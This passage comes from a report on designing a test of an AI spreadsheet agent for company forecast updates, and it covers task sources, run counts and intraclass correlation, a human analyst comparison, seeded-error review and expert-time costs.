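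The most direct measure of partial usefulness is the time an analyst needs to find and correct the errors. If a failed workbook takes 20 minutes to correct and the update takes two hours by hand, the agent has still saved time. That holds only if the analyst finds the errors, so the test needs a review stage.

### Where the workbooks come from

Two 2026 proposals could help a tester obtain tasks. One creates them from existing workbooks, and the other selects a few from a large collection.

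In *Back to the Future*, a program works out the orders in which someone could have built a workbook. For example, a chart of a calculated column cannot exist before the column does. The program then removes some of the later items, and an AI model writes instructions at three levels of detail for restoring them. For a workbook of heights and weights, the longest instruction gives the formula for body mass index (BMI) and the cells to fill, while the shortest asks only for a scatter chart of age and BMI. The method produced 2,977 tasks and took an average of less than seven minutes per workbook in a sample of 40.

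The level of detail in the instructions affects the scores. In one setup, Claude Opus 4.6 got 27% of the tasks entirely right with the longest instructions and 18% with the shortest. The memos in the forecast test should therefore be about as detailed as those the company's analysts receive. Vague instructions also make grading harder. In 26% of the failed attempts with the shortest instructions, the agent put its work in the wrong place. Some of this work may have been acceptable if the instructions did not say where it should go.

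The method does not yet produce tasks that require changing existing content, which is most of what a forecast update involves. A company that keeps old versions of its forecasts can create such tasks from them, using last quarter's file as the starting point and this quarter's as the reference solution, once experts have corrected any errors in it. Models are also less likely to have been trained on these private files than on the public collections that *Back to the Future* uses.

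Large benchmarks are expensive to run often. Vasilescu, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) report in *A Taxonomy and Taxonomy-Guided Benchmark Reduction for Spreadsheet Tasks* that one full run for Microsoft's Excel agent took about four hours and cost roughly $1,000. They looked for a subset of 7 to 30 tasks, out of 869, that would predict the full score, using data from 67 configurations, each combining a model with particular instructions, tools and safeguards. Their method adds one task at a time, choosing those that best predict the full score. When several tasks predict it almost equally well, it picks the one that adds the most variety according to a taxonomy of spreadsheet tasks, which covers features such as table size, data cleanliness, clarity of the instruction and the operations required.

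Choosing tasks for variety reduced accuracy little, if at all, and often improved the predictions. In a check on complete data, ten tasks chosen this way covered more of the taxonomy and predicted the scores of other configurations better than a set chosen for prediction alone. But subsets chosen from a short stretch of past results were poor at predicting the scores of much later configurations, sometimes worse than guessing the average score every time.

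A company running its first test can't use this selection method, because it has no past results to learn from. It can still use the taxonomy to check what its 60 workbooks leave out. When Vasilescu and colleagues applied the taxonomy to the first SpreadsheetBench, they found that nearly all the instructions were well specified, so the benchmark hardly tests how agents handle vague ones. After many agents have taken the forecast test, the company could use a subset of perhaps ten workbooks for quick checks between full runs, though it would have to choose a new subset as agents change.

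### How many workbooks and how many runs

Suppose the agent fills all 300 cells of the contractor's workbook correctly. If its true error rate is e, its chance of getting n independent formulas right is (1 − e)ⁿ. The highest error rate reasonably consistent with a perfect result is the one that makes this chance 5%. This rate, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval, is about 3/n for large n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have had no complications in a series of operations.

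The 300 formulas are copies of 30 root formulas, so the limit is about 3/30, or 10% (9.5% by the exact calculation). It would be 3/300, or 1%, if all 300 were independent. An agent that gets 5% of root formulas wrong would produce a perfect workbook of this kind about one time in five (0.95³⁰ = 0.21). There may be fewer than 30 independent chances for error, because an agent that misreads the memo can get several root formulas wrong at once.

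Running the agent ten times on the same workbook would produce 3,000 cells, but they would all depend on one memo and one layout. An agent that happens to understand both may succeed every time and then fail on the next company's file. Repeated attempts at the same task often have the same result. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 desktop tasks five times each. It succeeded every time on 42 tasks and never on six, so the result varied on only two.

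Results vary more on other tasks. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of visual software development, the same model made three attempts at each of 29 game tasks. It solved 10 every time, 8 once or twice, and 11 never. On an expense reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Claude Opus model and a Qwen model had the same best score, but the Qwen model did not reach it reliably, so a single run could have made the two look equally good.

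The value of repeated runs depends on how much of the variation in results comes from differences between tasks. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) measures this share with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 1 if every run of a task has the same result, and 0 if runs of the same task are no more alike than runs of different tasks. The number of independent attempts that a set of runs is worth is:

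total runs ÷ (1 + (runs per task − 1) × ρ)

The results in *cua-speedrun* imply a ρ of about 0.93, so its 250 runs gave about as much information as 53 independent attempts. The loss of information can be much greater when one source produces many similar questions. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule and a ρ of about 0.9, so its thousands of questions gave only about as much information as 130 independent ones.

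The next table shows four ways to allocate 180 runs in the forecast test. Its figures are based on the assumptions that ρ is 0.7, which is a judgement, and that the agent passes about half of the workbooks.

| Workbooks | Runs of each | Equivalent independent attempts | 95% margin for the pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 1.4 | No useful estimate |
| 10 | 18 | 14 | ±26 points |
| 60 | 3 | 75 | ±11 points |
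| 180 | 1 | 180 | ±7 points |

Running 180 workbooks once each would give the most precise pass rate, but running 60 workbooks three times each requires only a third as much preparation. It also shows how often the agent succeeds on the same workbook in all three runs, which matters to a company that will run each update only once.

This test is too small to detect slight improvements. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran 12 agent configurations ten times each on 500 programming tasks. The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports their calculation that detecting a gain of two points takes about nine runs of all 500 tasks, and detecting a gain of one point takes about 36. With 60 workbooks, the difference between two agents would have a margin of error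 of about 16 points if each agent had its own set of workbooks. Giving both agents the same workbooks usually narrows that margin.

Even if the agent passed all 60 workbooks in every run, its true failure rate on similar workbooks could be almost 5%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 different workbooks without a failure.

### The human comparison group

The company wants to know whether the agent could replace a first draft by its own analysts, so it should recruit people who do such updates at work. Panko recommends at least 30 to 50 people per condition, with the number based on a calculation of how large an effect the study could detect. He also advises against mixing experienced professionals with novices, because that requires a much larger sample.

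Thirty analysts could each update four workbooks, which the tester would assign at random so that two people attempt each workbook. The analysts would get the same memo and files as the agent and have two hours per workbook, without AI tools. The tester would save their first draft and the version they hand in after checking it.

The analysis should use the workbook as its unit, just as *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) uses the task, with 15 tasks that each model attempted five times under each condition. A computer draws 60 workbooks at random from the 60, allowing repeats, and calculates the difference between the agent's and the analysts' pass rates. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the differences form the confidence interval. Each draw keeps all the runs of a workbook together, so three successes on an easy file do not count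 as three separate pieces of evidence.

### The review stage

The same analysts then review 60 files, one from each workbook, and each analyst sees only workbooks they have not updated. Twenty files are clean, 20 contain seeded errors, and 20 contain errors the agent made. Each analyst reviews six files, two of each kind, without knowing which is which, so every file gets three reviews. They have an hour per file, long enough to read 100 root formulas at the pace software inspectors use.

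The 40 seeded errors vary in difficulty. In the contractor's workbook, an easy one might be a labour formula that adds the wage instead of multiplying by it. A harder one would be a total that leaves out a quarter. A wage rise that starts in the fourth quarter instead of the third would be harder still, because a reviewer can notice it only by checking the memo. Each seeded file has one, two or three errors, because the number of errors in a file can affect the detection rate, as it did for Claude Opus 4.8 in the health-economic workbooks.

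The clean files make it possible to count false alarms. A reviewer who raises none on 20 clean files could still raise one on up to 14% of such files, so fewer clean files would reveal little about the false-alarm rate. An expert should examine every error reviewers report in a clean file, since some may be real errors that the experts missed when preparing the reference solution.

Many researchers doubt that seeded errors resemble natural ones. Panko advises against using seeded errors and recommends spreadsheets from development experiments instead. In a paper in *Software Engineering Methods in Spreadsheets* (Hermans, Paige and Sestoft, 2014), Hofer and colleagues note that researchers often create faulty spreadsheets by automatically altering correct ones. These changes may not match the mistakes people make. Some test files also favour a particular tool, for example by containing only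 one error.

The forecast test can measure how much this matters. The tester compared the agent's workbooks with reference solutions in the first stage, so they already know where many of the agent's natural errors are. If reviewers find 70% of the seeded errors but only 40% of the agent's own, the seeded errors were probably too easy to find, and the company should plan on the lower figure. The gap could also arise because the agent's own errors are in workbooks it handled badly, which may be harder to review. To check this, the tester could seed errors in corrected copies of those workbooks and give them to other reviewers.

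Seeded errors are still necessary because a good agent may make too few natural errors to measure a detection rate, and those few may not include the most damaging kinds.

The company can give the same 60 files to an AI reviewer, but repeating the review with the same model may add little. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten judgements of the same item by one model were equivalent to only 1.1 to 1.8 independent judgements on the benchmark VerifyBench.

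### The cost of expert time

The strongest practical objection to a test like this is the amount of expert time it requires. *SpreadsheetBench 2* took about five hours of expert work per task, and *MBABench-2.0* took about 21, including work on its grading system. At those rates, preparing 60 workbooks would take roughly 280 to 1,240 hours. The 30 analysts would need another 420 hours for their updates and reviews.

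A program can compare all 300 attempts by the agent and the analysts with the reference solutions. Experts then need to check only the failures, in case the reference is wrong or the answer is a valid alternative, and one in ten of the passes. If half of the attempts fail and each check takes an hour, the checks add about 165 hours, bringing the whole test to roughly 900 to 1,800 hours.

Most of this work happens only once. The reference solutions and the analysts' results can be used to test later agents as long as the workbooks stay private and the company's work doesn't change much. Testing another agent with a similar failure rate would take about 100 hours of expert checks, plus 60 hours if analysts review 20 of its failed workbooks.

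A company that cannot afford this could start by running the agent once on each of 20 varied workbooks. The pass rate would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, which is too wide to rank similar agents but would still distinguish an agent that usually fails from one that usually succeeds.
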